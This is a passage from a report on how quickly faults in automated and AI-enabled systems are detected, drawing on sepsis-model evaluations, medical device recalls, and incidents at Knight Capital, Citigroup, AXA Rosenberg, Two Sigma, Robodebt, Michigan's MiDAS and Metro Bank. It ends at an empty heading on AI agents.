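| AUC, range across the four systems | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better everywhere, but most of the patients it flagged still didn't have sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed between hospitals. It was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold, even with an unchanged model.

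How researchers score predictions also affects a model's measured performance. At Michigan, the second version's AUC was 82% when Wong and colleagues scored each hospital visit once, but 72% when they scored every prediction made during the visit. A hospital that switched methods between two reviews could easily mistake the difference for drift. Earlier evaluations of the first version ranged from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and differences in patients and methods could account for much of that range. None of these figures shows how fast the model declined at a single hospital.

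The Michigan researchers published their finding about three years after the model's release. They worked at a hospital that used the model, but found the problem through a research project, not through Epic's own validation. Replacing the model has taken longer. In August 2025, three years after the second version came out, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, while 95 used the second. A local test before first use, counting only predictions made early enough to help, would probably have done more good than any number of later reviews based on Epic's definition.

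### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Recall records cover many more products than the sepsis studies, but in less detail. In the United States, a recall means that a company removes or corrects a product that violates Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Of all 182, 79 (43%) came within a year of the FDA clearing the device for sale.

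The risk of a first recall fell as devices got older. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues' figures imply a yearly risk of about 1.6% over the next two years and 0.9% over the two after that. If new faults follow the same pattern, the square-root formula suggests checking about half as often by the fourth year as in the first. But recall dates show when companies acted on faults, which may differ from when the faults began.

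Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and counted 43 with recalls. Half of those recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. For a design error present from the start, the time from authorisation to recall includes the delay in detecting the error and the time the company took to decide on a recall. If a later software update introduced the error, the delay was shorter.

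Few recalls of AI-enabled medical devices seem to come from the kind of drift that statistical alarms are designed to detect. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) analysed the causes of 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 42%, and changes to software for about 4%. Drift was not among the 17 recorded causes, although some cases may have been classed as software design or been among the 23% that companies were still investigating. Across all devices cleared by the same route, the share still under investigation was only 9%.

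Reported problems with how people used a device were a stronger warning sign of a recall. In Ren and colleagues' data, 12 of the 31 devices with such problems had a recall, compared with 31 of the other 872. A hospital that monitored only a model's accuracy could miss these problems, because staff may apply an accurate model to the wrong patients or misread its output.

Manufacturers start most recalls themselves and analyse the causes, but the records don't show who first noticed the problem. It could have been a doctor, hospital staff doing routine monitoring or the company's engineers. Ren and colleagues searched US reports of device problems, which come from both users and manufacturers, and safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found no report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so a regulator that waited for public reports would have had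 no warning about roughly half of them.

Testing before sale may reduce recalls. After adjusting for factors such as manufacturer type and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Validated devices may also come from more careful companies, so testing might not account for the whole difference.

### Models and sites missing from the evidence

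Models that fail badly tend to go out of use, so later researchers can't study them. Suppose a company runs 100 models. In the first year, 20 lose 20 percentage points of accuracy and the company withdraws them, while the other 80 lose two points each. The average loss is 5.6 points, but a researcher who studies the surviving models in the second year will report a loss of two. McLean and Pontiff avoided this problem by following signals from a published list whether or not they still made money, but only signals with impressive past returns get onto such a list.

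*When to Retrain* needed datasets with a clear loss of accuracy to compare its policies, so its results can't show how common such losses are. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so they may have missed many faults that manufacturers corrected with routine updates.

Health systems that publish evaluations are unusual. All four in Wong and colleagues' study had researchers able to test the model and had adjusted it to their own patients before using it. US hospitals commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally. The model may perform worse at those hospitals without anyone measuring it.

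Acting on a prediction can change the outcome that researchers later use to judge it. If a doctor treats an infection early because of a sepsis alert, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert then counts as a false alarm. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. They found that recorded sepsis rates stayed the same after the hospitals switched to the second version, which suggests that the switch had little effect on the labels. But the hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the first version, which may have influenced the earlier rates too.

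Retraining hides decline more completely. If a lender updates its model every quarter and accuracy stays at 90%, the record doesn't show whether the updates prevented a large drop in accuracy or made no difference. The lender could find out by keeping an old version running silently on new applications, as the four health systems did with the first sepsis model. If the old version is still as accurate as the current model after a year, quarterly retraining is probably unnecessary. If it has fallen well behind after two months, quarterly retraining is too infrequent. As with all repayment data, the comparison leaves out applicants the lender refused.

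## Incident reports from trading and fund management

After a serious trading error, regulators can demand a firm's emails, logs and code, so they can find out who first noticed the fault and what they did about it, which field studies seldom show. Their published orders reconstruct some errors almost to the second. The orders cover only errors that lost enough money to prompt an investigation, so a firm whose automatic limit stopped a faulty program after one second is unlikely to appear in them. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a missed warning look more obvious than it did to a busy trader.

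### A missed server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost control of the router's orders for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the securities markets, investigated and found that the fault was seven years old (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

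The router once had a function called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test Power Peg again. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete. Nothing switched it on until 2012, so the fault caused no harm before then.

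In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff began installing the code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. On that server, the flag still started Power Peg. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

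The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, after orders for pre-market trading had reached the router, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff the error message "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. Although the emails named the function at fault, nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem later.

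After the market opened, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

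The SEC identified two missing controls that could have stopped the excess orders much sooner. One would have compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. If a customer ordered 1,000 shares and the router had already bought 1,000, this control would have blocked the next purchase. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

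The other missing control was an automatic limit on the firm's positions. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router in about a second. If losses had grown in proportion to positions, the firm would have lost about $140,000. Even a $50 million limit, set high to avoid false alarms, would have stopped the router in about 20 seconds. The comparison of orders would probably have been faster still, but unlike a position limit, it can't detect an error in the customer's own order.

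Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in the account as soon as the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes passed after people had noticed that something was wrong. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

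In one attempted repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers as well. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the proportion reaching Power Peg would have risen from one eighth to 100%. The fault was in the previous version, although going back to the previous version is often a sensible response to trouble just after a release. Disconnecting the router first would have been safe whatever the cause.

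Knight also had periodic reviews. Its procedures required a compliance analyst to check the reviewers' work twice a year, and the chief executive signed an annual certification in March 2012. In its announcement of the case, the SEC (2013) said that the firm's assessment had largely listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. The firm changed that system but didn't consider whether others could also send erroneous orders.

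More reviews of this kind would still have missed faults outside their coverage, as more frequent partial tests of a pipeline valve do. The error on the missed server also existed for at most five days before it caused the loss, so even a good monthly review would probably have come too late. A second technician, or a program that compared the code on all eight servers, could have found the error on the day of installation. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

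### 711 warnings at Citigroup

Citigroup's London trading company had many of the automatic controls that Knight lacked. On 2 May 2022, they stopped most of a mistaken order, but the rest caused a loss of $48 million. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, reconstructed the morning's events in its *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. At 8:54 the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for dollar value. One unit cost $7,684.40, so the order was for about $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

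The trader did check the total, but a price feed was unavailable and the software used a price of −1 instead. The field the trader checked multiplied the mistaken entry by −1, so it could not reveal the mistake. It showed −58,000,000, which contained the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total. If the software had shown an error instead of substituting a price, the trader might have looked elsewhere.

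At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. Most came from soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the rest from hard blocks, which a trader can't. One soft block applied to any order with a total value above $100 million. Because the price was missing, its warning showed only that the total could not be found. Citigroup's other UK regulator is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of large firms. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), this warning was at the bottom of the list.

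The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. The hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of the order, and the trader clicked "OK" in a final confirmation box for the remaining $196 billion.

Traders had some reason not to take the warning box seriously. In November 2020, another mistaken order had gone ahead after a trader closed the same kind of box. That trader said it often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. People who see many harmless warnings learn to dismiss them, just as some users approve nearly every request from a programming agent.

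The 711 warnings also had a single cause, so one message would have been more useful: "This order is worth $444 billion. Your limit is $100 million." The software could have asked the trader to type the total before continuing. Better still, a hard block on the total would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the incident.

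Once the order reached the trading algorithm, monitoring failed too. Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, the system produced 284 alerts, each for an order worth more than $25 million. The team that usually watched these alerts was on scheduled leave. At 8:48 it had handed the job to a desk that mainly monitored clients' orders, and that desk didn't escalate the alerts. When European share prices fell, the desk's staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why, although their own monitoring system listed the orders responsible.

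A second team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the desk at 9:31, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had already found the error. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk system to check that a colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The system should have shown a position of plus $1.075 billion, but it showed minus $800 million, and the figure was changing rapidly. The trader went back to the order, saw the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. This check worked because the trader could compare Citigroup's actual position with an independently known figure.

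In the 14 minutes of trading, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion that had reached the algorithm. Automatic controls had suspended 242 of the 284 orders. The algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which gave people time to intervene. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% in the first five minutes. The loss averaged about $3.5 million a minute. If it had built up evenly and the desk had cancelled the order one minute after the last of the 284 alerts, the loss would have been about $4 million.

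More frequent review would have helped with one of Citigroup's controls. The algorithm suspended trading in a stock if its price moved more than a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it for 26 months. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more and reduced the amount sold. A quarterly review of thresholds should have caught this, and an expiry date would have ended the temporary setting without a review.

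Reviews had already found most of the other weaknesses. The PRA describes ten reports by Citigroup's internal auditors and compliance staff between 2018 and 2021 that found shortcomings in its trading controls. In August 2020 the auditors warned that nobody in the region was monitoring whether traders overrode soft blocks appropriately. Citigroup fixed most of the problems these reports identified, but it tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. The PRA thinks such a test could have exposed gaps between the systems.

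An earlier incident shows why the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that all is well. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a redundant check, and a software bug switched off its control against duplicate orders at the same time. In May an algorithm began to send about 600 orders a second for a single stock. Because the control was off, Citigroup's monitors received no alert, and the stock exchange noticed the problem at 14:27. By the time staff stopped the orders, at 14:45, the algorithm had sent 1,066,493. That would take about 30 minutes at 600 a second, so it had probably been running for about 12 minutes when the exchange noticed. The control had been off for some four months without anyone noticing. A monthly test with a planted duplicate, like the one in the invented lender's alarm design, would have exposed the fault within weeks.

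The FCA fined the company £27.8 million for the 2022 incident. The PRA fined it £33.9 million for failings in its trading controls between 2018 and 2022.

### A missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg

The errors at Knight and Citigroup showed up in the firms' positions within minutes, but a coding error at AXA Rosenberg, a California fund manager, gave no such signal. The firm's computer model chose investments largely without human involvement, and the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes its three parts. The first evaluated companies by their earnings and valuation, the second estimated risks, and the third, the optimizer, weighed those evaluations against the risks to recommend a portfolio.

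The risk part covered risks specific to one company and common factor risks, which affect many companies at once, such as a slump in an industry or a country. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of this part, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimizer. Some figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, so a 5% risk could arrive as 5 from one component and 0.05 from another. The programmers' code failed to convert the decimals. As a result, the common factor risks looked close to zero next to the percentages, and the optimizer practically ignored them.

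Suppose the shares of 20 banks look cheap. A working optimizer buys some of them and then stops, because a banking crisis would hit them all together. If it doesn't account for the shared risk, it treats them as 20 independent investments and keeps buying. The client's portfolio then depends too heavily on one industry.

The firm tested the new version before launch, but its simulations did not reveal the error, and nobody independent checked the two programmers' code. Ordinary performance reviews were unlikely to find it later. Holding too many bank shares raises a portfolio's return when banks do well and lowers it when they do badly, so the error changed the risk more reliably than the return. Even when a strategy has stopped working altogether, statistically significant evidence of the failure can take years to accumulate, as the earlier calculation with Sharpe ratios showed. The error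 also coincided with the financial crisis, when volatile markets could plausibly explain almost any loss. The SEC counted losses in only 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios, so an average across all of them would have diluted the effect.

The portfolios' holdings were a better clue to the error than their returns. Clients complained that they were too exposed to particular industries, and by early 2009 these complaints had led a team in London to start testing the model. In June 2009, before the London team had found the cause, an employee in California compared the model's risk component with a new version, noticed unexpected results, and traced them to the missing conversion.

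The discovery came 26 months after launch, as a by-product of building the next version. The new version provided an outside reference, which the staff sampling overdraft decisions at Commonwealth Bank did not have. A simple test could have provided one on the first day. Someone could have doubled the common factor risk of bank shares in a test run and checked whether the optimizer recommended fewer of them. A nearly unchanged portfolio would have shown that the connection was broken.

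The employee reported the error in late June and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told those who knew about it to keep quiet and not to fix it yet, according to the SEC (2011). The London team came close to finding the error in August, and some employees admitted it to the team in early September. Later that month the firm's investment committee approved a change that would correct the error, though some members didn't know the error existed. The firm corrected its US portfolios in September and the others in late October and early November.

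In late November an employee told the chief executive about the error. The firm investigated internally and disclosed the error to SEC examiners on 31 March 2010, after they had arrived for an inspection. Clients learned of it on 15 April, more than nine months after its discovery. In July 2009 the firm had told one client that market volatility explained the poor results.

The firm required staff to tell one of three senior officers about any breakdown of risk controls that caused a loss of $25,000. This error caused a loss more than 8,000 times that amount, so the rule applied, but it depended on the same people who had decided to keep the error secret.

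The consultancy Cornerstone Research calculated the clients' loss by estimating how much extra exposure to each common factor the error had given each account each month. It multiplied this by the factor's return and the money invested in the account. For example, if the error gave a $100 million account an extra 5 percentage points of exposure to energy companies, and the energy factor fell by 4% that month, the error cost the account 0.2%, or $200,000. Cornerstone assumed that the account would have kept this money invested, so it carried the loss forward into the following months.

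The total was $216,806,864, an average of about $357,000 for each affected portfolio. The figure is uncertain because it depends on estimates of what the portfolios would have held under a correct model. AXA Rosenberg repaid the full amount to clients and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg received a lifetime ban from the securities industry, according to InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life*. The SEC (2012) publicly credited a former senior executive for cooperating with its investigation, partly to guide others who might come forward.

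### An open database at Two Sigma

Employees at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that also trades with computer models, warned the firm that many people had unrestricted access to a database containing the parameters of some models. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, such as the weight it gives to one signal. In January 2025 the SEC found that the firm had taken four years to deal with the vulnerabilities, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

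The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that, during that time, Jian Wu, who developed models at Two Sigma, manipulated them without authorisation to obtain millions of dollars in pay. Federal prosecutors have charged him with fraud and money laundering. When the firm uncovered the changes, he allegedly made more to hide the earlier ones, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025). The firm dismissed him in 2024.

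Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court filing, he blamed Two Sigma's weak controls and reckless investment decisions, and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The regulator and Wu disagree about who caused the losses, but both describe a firm where people could change the models too freely.

Staff noticed the weakness in who could open the database and told the firm, so detection and escalation worked, but correction took four years. A monthly review of access rights would have found the same weakness about 48 times in that period. The firm would have gained more from setting a deadline and naming a manager with the power to close the database to anyone who didn't need it.

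More frequent checks could have helped detect the unauthorised changes themselves. A program could compare the parameters in use with an approved list every night and report any difference the next morning. But if Wu's account of common practice is right, it would have reported many changes that researchers considered normal. It would also have to run where the researchers could not alter it. Someone hiding changes could restore the approved values before a scheduled check, so unannounced checks or a permanent log of every change would be safer.

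Returns would have been a poor way to detect the problem here, as they were at AXA Rosenberg, and the person who changed a parameter may be the one explaining the results.

### Which checks would have shortened the delay

The table puts the four cases side by side.

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | 2005, harmless until 1 August 2012 | 2 May 2022, 8:54 | April 2007 | Before staff reported it |
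| First warning | 8:01, first of 97 emails | 8:56, box with 711 warnings | Client complaints, by early 2009 | Staff reports |
| Someone recognises a problem | About 9:30 | 9:07 | June 2009 | At the time of the reports |
| Stopped or corrected | About 10:15 | 9:10:30 | September to November 2009 | About four years after the reports |
| Loss and penalties | Over $460 million; $12 million penalty | $48 million; £61.6 million in fines | $217 million; $25 million penalty | Wu denies responsibility for the losses |

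At its average rate, Knight lost as much in 21 minutes as AXA Rosenberg's clients lost in about two and a half years. If losses build up steadily and every check catches the fault, keeping the average loss per fault to $1 million would take a check every 12 seconds at Knight and every 35 seconds at Citigroup, which is not realistic for human review. At AXA Rosenberg it would take a check about every eight days, which is realistic.

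Knight lacked a check on the installation, an automatic limit and the authority to disconnect the router. Faster detection alone would have reduced the loss only slightly after the market opened, because senior staff saw the growing position almost immediately. An earlier response to the emails could have prevented the whole loss, but only if someone had been assigned to read them.

Citigroup needed a hard block on the total value of an order and a monitoring desk that understood its alerts. Reviewing thresholds more often would have reduced the loss but probably not prevented it, because the order would still have reached the market.

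Weekly performance reviews at AXA Rosenberg would have met the eight-day interval but had little chance of finding the error. A test of whether the optimizer responded to common risks would have found it, and would have been needed only once for each new version. From June 2009 the firm knew about the error but was not open about it. About a tenth of the time that US portfolios ran on the faulty code came after that point.

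The formulas for the best review interval assume that finding a fault leads promptly to its repair. At Citigroup, the repair took three and a half minutes after the trader saw the wrong position. It took most of an hour at Knight, three to four months at AXA Rosenberg and four years at Two Sigma. More frequent reviews would not have shortened any of these times.

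## Incident reports from welfare, banking compliance and AI agents

Knight Capital could see from its positions within minutes that something was wrong. A welfare agency that demands money from people who don't owe it has no such warning, because the mistake brings money in. Michigan's income from fraud penalties rose sharply after the state automated its fraud findings, according to the Detroit newspaper Metro Times. A bank that fails to screen payments for money laundering may see no change in its profits. Outsiders learn about such errors mostly from inquiries, auditors, courts and regulators, often years later.

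### False debts from averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government set up Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments using yearly income totals from the tax office, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. The department averaged each total over the year, as if people earned the same amount every fortnight.

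Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. A student has no income for the first half of the year and receives the full A$500. She then leaves the benefit and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the second half. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing.

| While she was on the benefit | True figures | After averaging |
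|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Her yearly income is A$26,000 in both columns, so a reviewer who checked that the department copied the tax figure correctly would find no error. A test on people with steady jobs would also miss the problem, because averaging gives the right answer for them. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that many welfare recipients don't have steady earnings, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. A bank statement from the first half of the year would have shown that the student's debt was false, but the department could raise a debt from averaged figures without payslips or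 other evidence.

In January and February 2015, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services repeatedly told the Department of Human Services that it might need a change in the law, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The proposal that later went to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging.

Complaints followed soon after the launch. In *Royal commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023), the Australian member of parliament Andrew Wilkie recalls taking constituents' complaints to the Ombudsman and ministers as early as 2016. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's banking regulator, APRA, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, from Community Legal Centres Australia, describes several official inquiries and numerous individual cases in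 which a tribunal rejected the use of averaging. These rulings could cancel individual debts, but the department kept using the method.

About two-thirds of Robodebt's lifespan came after the end of 2016. If debts had built up evenly, stopping the scheme then would have prevented about A$1.2 billion of them. The true figure is probably higher, because the scheme began as a pilot and later budgets expanded it, according to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry the government set up in 2022. In July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report was released.

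### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment claims. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When a claim didn't match an employer's wage records, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. It had no way of judging intent, but it made a finding of intentional fraud against anyone who didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. It made the same finding against people who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said they hadn't meant to give false information.

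The penalties were up to four times the overpayment. One woman who had not answered a questionnaire in her online account received a bill for $34,475, of which $7,095 was the alleged overpayment. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding after the deadline. The agency then took the money from their tax refunds or wages.

A consulting firm had suggested that the software only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let the software issue decisions automatically. The firm also proposed spreading a claimant's earnings evenly over time when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable details, much as Robodebt did.

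The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the first batch of cases the agency reviewed. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind this figure, and the Associated Press (2017) notes that the computer had handled all of these cases without staff. Later figures come from Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

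| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases the computer started and an investigator then handled | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases in the final review | 62,784 | 70% |

If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings. The final review left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. In most of the reversed cases, people had not intended fraud but had received benefits they weren't entitled to, so they could still owe money. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency agreed to refund $20.8 million.

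The 44% reversal rate shows that many wrong decisions got through even when a person was involved. Staff could apply the same rules as the software, and an investigator who treated a missing reply as fraud would make the same mistake. The lower rate may also reflect differences between the cases that did and didn't go to investigators.

In August 2015, the agency's director switched off the automatic fraud findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. This account comes from the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The court had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs. A lawyer who led the agency's policy unit testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. The director said she had been unaware of any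 problems. Another manager testified that he and the lawyer had looked into whether the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and had not found that it did.

An appeals court later ruled in favour of the director and the lawyer because the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The automatic findings had run for 22 months, and reviewing them took until August 2017, two years after they stopped.

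### Complaints and appeals as an early warning

Michigan's backlog of appeals waiting for a judge was a measurable warning. It peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, four months before the agency stopped the automatic findings, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). A backlog can also grow because claims rise or judges leave, so the share of decisions that fail on review is a better measure of error. When the agency reviewed most of a group of about 8,500 fraud cases from the administrative court, it confirmed fraud in only 8% of them, according to Metro Times.

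A sample of 20 appealed fraud findings would have been enough to notice this. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency's decisions that reached them. At that rate, about eight of the 20 would fail. If only 8% were sound, about 18 would fail, and the chance of seeing 17 or more failures at the 41% rate is less than one in 10,000. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so this method can't measure the error rate for everyone, but it can show that a new system's decisions fail on appeal more often than the old one's did.

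Complaints can arrive even sooner. The agency's final review implies that the computer alone made about 34,000 wrong fraud findings in 22 months, or roughly 50 a day. If one person in 50 had complained, the agency would have received about one complaint a day. But many complaints would have come late, because people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund.

An agency could require staff to record which rule produced each overturned decision and to look for other decisions that used it, so that they don't treat complaints with the same cause as separate cases. In Australia, the agency could have listed every debt that depended on averaging after the first tribunal ruling against it. Putting those debts on hold would have limited the exposure while lawyers worked out whether the ruling applied more widely.

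Complaints are least likely to reveal an error when the people affected benefit from it or don't know about it. The Commonwealth Bank customers who received overdrafts they couldn't afford had little reason to object at first, and customers are unlikely to complain that a bank has failed to check their payments for money laundering.

### Payments that Metro Bank never monitored

On 6 June 2016, the British bank Metro Bank began using software to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering. The FCA fined it £16.7 million in 2024 because more than 60 million transactions, worth over £51 billion, had gone unmonitored. This was about 6% of all transactions and 7.6% of their value.

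The software received records of customers, accounts and transactions from a separate database. It accepted a transaction only if it already held the matching account record. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, a mistake in how the code handled dates stopped the database from sending the account record. The software then rejected every transaction on that account until someone updated the record. This error affected about 166,000 accounts and caused at least 46.7 million of the unmonitored transactions.

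Staff could not have found the fault by reviewing alerts, however often they did it, because the software produced alerts only about transactions it had accepted, not about the missing ones. The fault had also been present since the first day, so it caused no drop in the number of alerts that staff could have noticed.

A completeness check compares the records that should have entered a system with those that did. The normal difference is zero, so the check needs no past data and can find a fault that was present at launch. But it matters what the check counts. In an invented example, customers open 100 accounts in a day, and 30 of those accounts have transactions that day.

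| Stage | Accounts | Transactions |
|---|---|---|
| In the bank's own records | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sent to the monitoring software | 70 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 70 | 900 |
| Rejected | 0 | 100 |

If the bank checks only that records sent equal records accepted plus rejected, both columns balance. The bank can find the fault by comparing the 100 accounts in its own records with the 70 that the software accepted, or by asking why the software rejected 100 transactions. Metro Bank compared the accounts in July 2019 and found about 238,000 missing from the software. Most were missing because of the date error, and nearly all the rest had never had a transaction.

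By then the bank already knew about the error. Staff had found it on 17 April 2019 while testing an upgrade to another system, almost three years after the launch. AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion was also found during work on a new version. Metro Bank took another 95 days to fix its error. Rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 in July 2019 to 438 in August. In December 2020, the bank began comparing daily counts of records sent, accepted and rejected, and sending automatic emails when the totals didn't match.

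Less senior staff had raised concerns about rejected records much earlier. IT staff recognised the risk in March 2016, before the launch. In January 2018, the committee responsible for financial crime agreed to review the problem, but then deleted the decision from its minutes because the concern had "not yet been substantiated". In April 2018, an internal report warned that a record the database failed to extract "may fail silently", although its writers didn't know about the date error. Another committee ranked rejected records among its top five risks. In August 2018, that committee stopped tracking the problem and left it with a junior employee who was moving to a different team.

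The lack of a reliable number probably made the warnings easier to dismiss. The April 2018 report found that the software had rejected 10.8% of transactions the month before. A summary for senior staff put the share at about 26%, and an outside firm put it at about 20% a year later. The bank's own internal transactions, which didn't need monitoring, were adding thousands of rejected records a day. Metro Bank didn't remove them from the data feed until December 2020. If it had done so in 2016, the committee could have seen how many customer transactions were missing.

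If the missing transactions had been spread evenly over time, about 22 million would have come after the meeting in January 2018. The software couldn't process old transactions, so Metro Bank had to apply its monitoring rules to them in a separate exercise. A coding error in that exercise left out more than 1,400 customers, and an audit found the error. By the time the work ended in March 2022, it had led to 153 additional suspicious activity reports to the authorities, some probably years late.

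### AI agents in 2026

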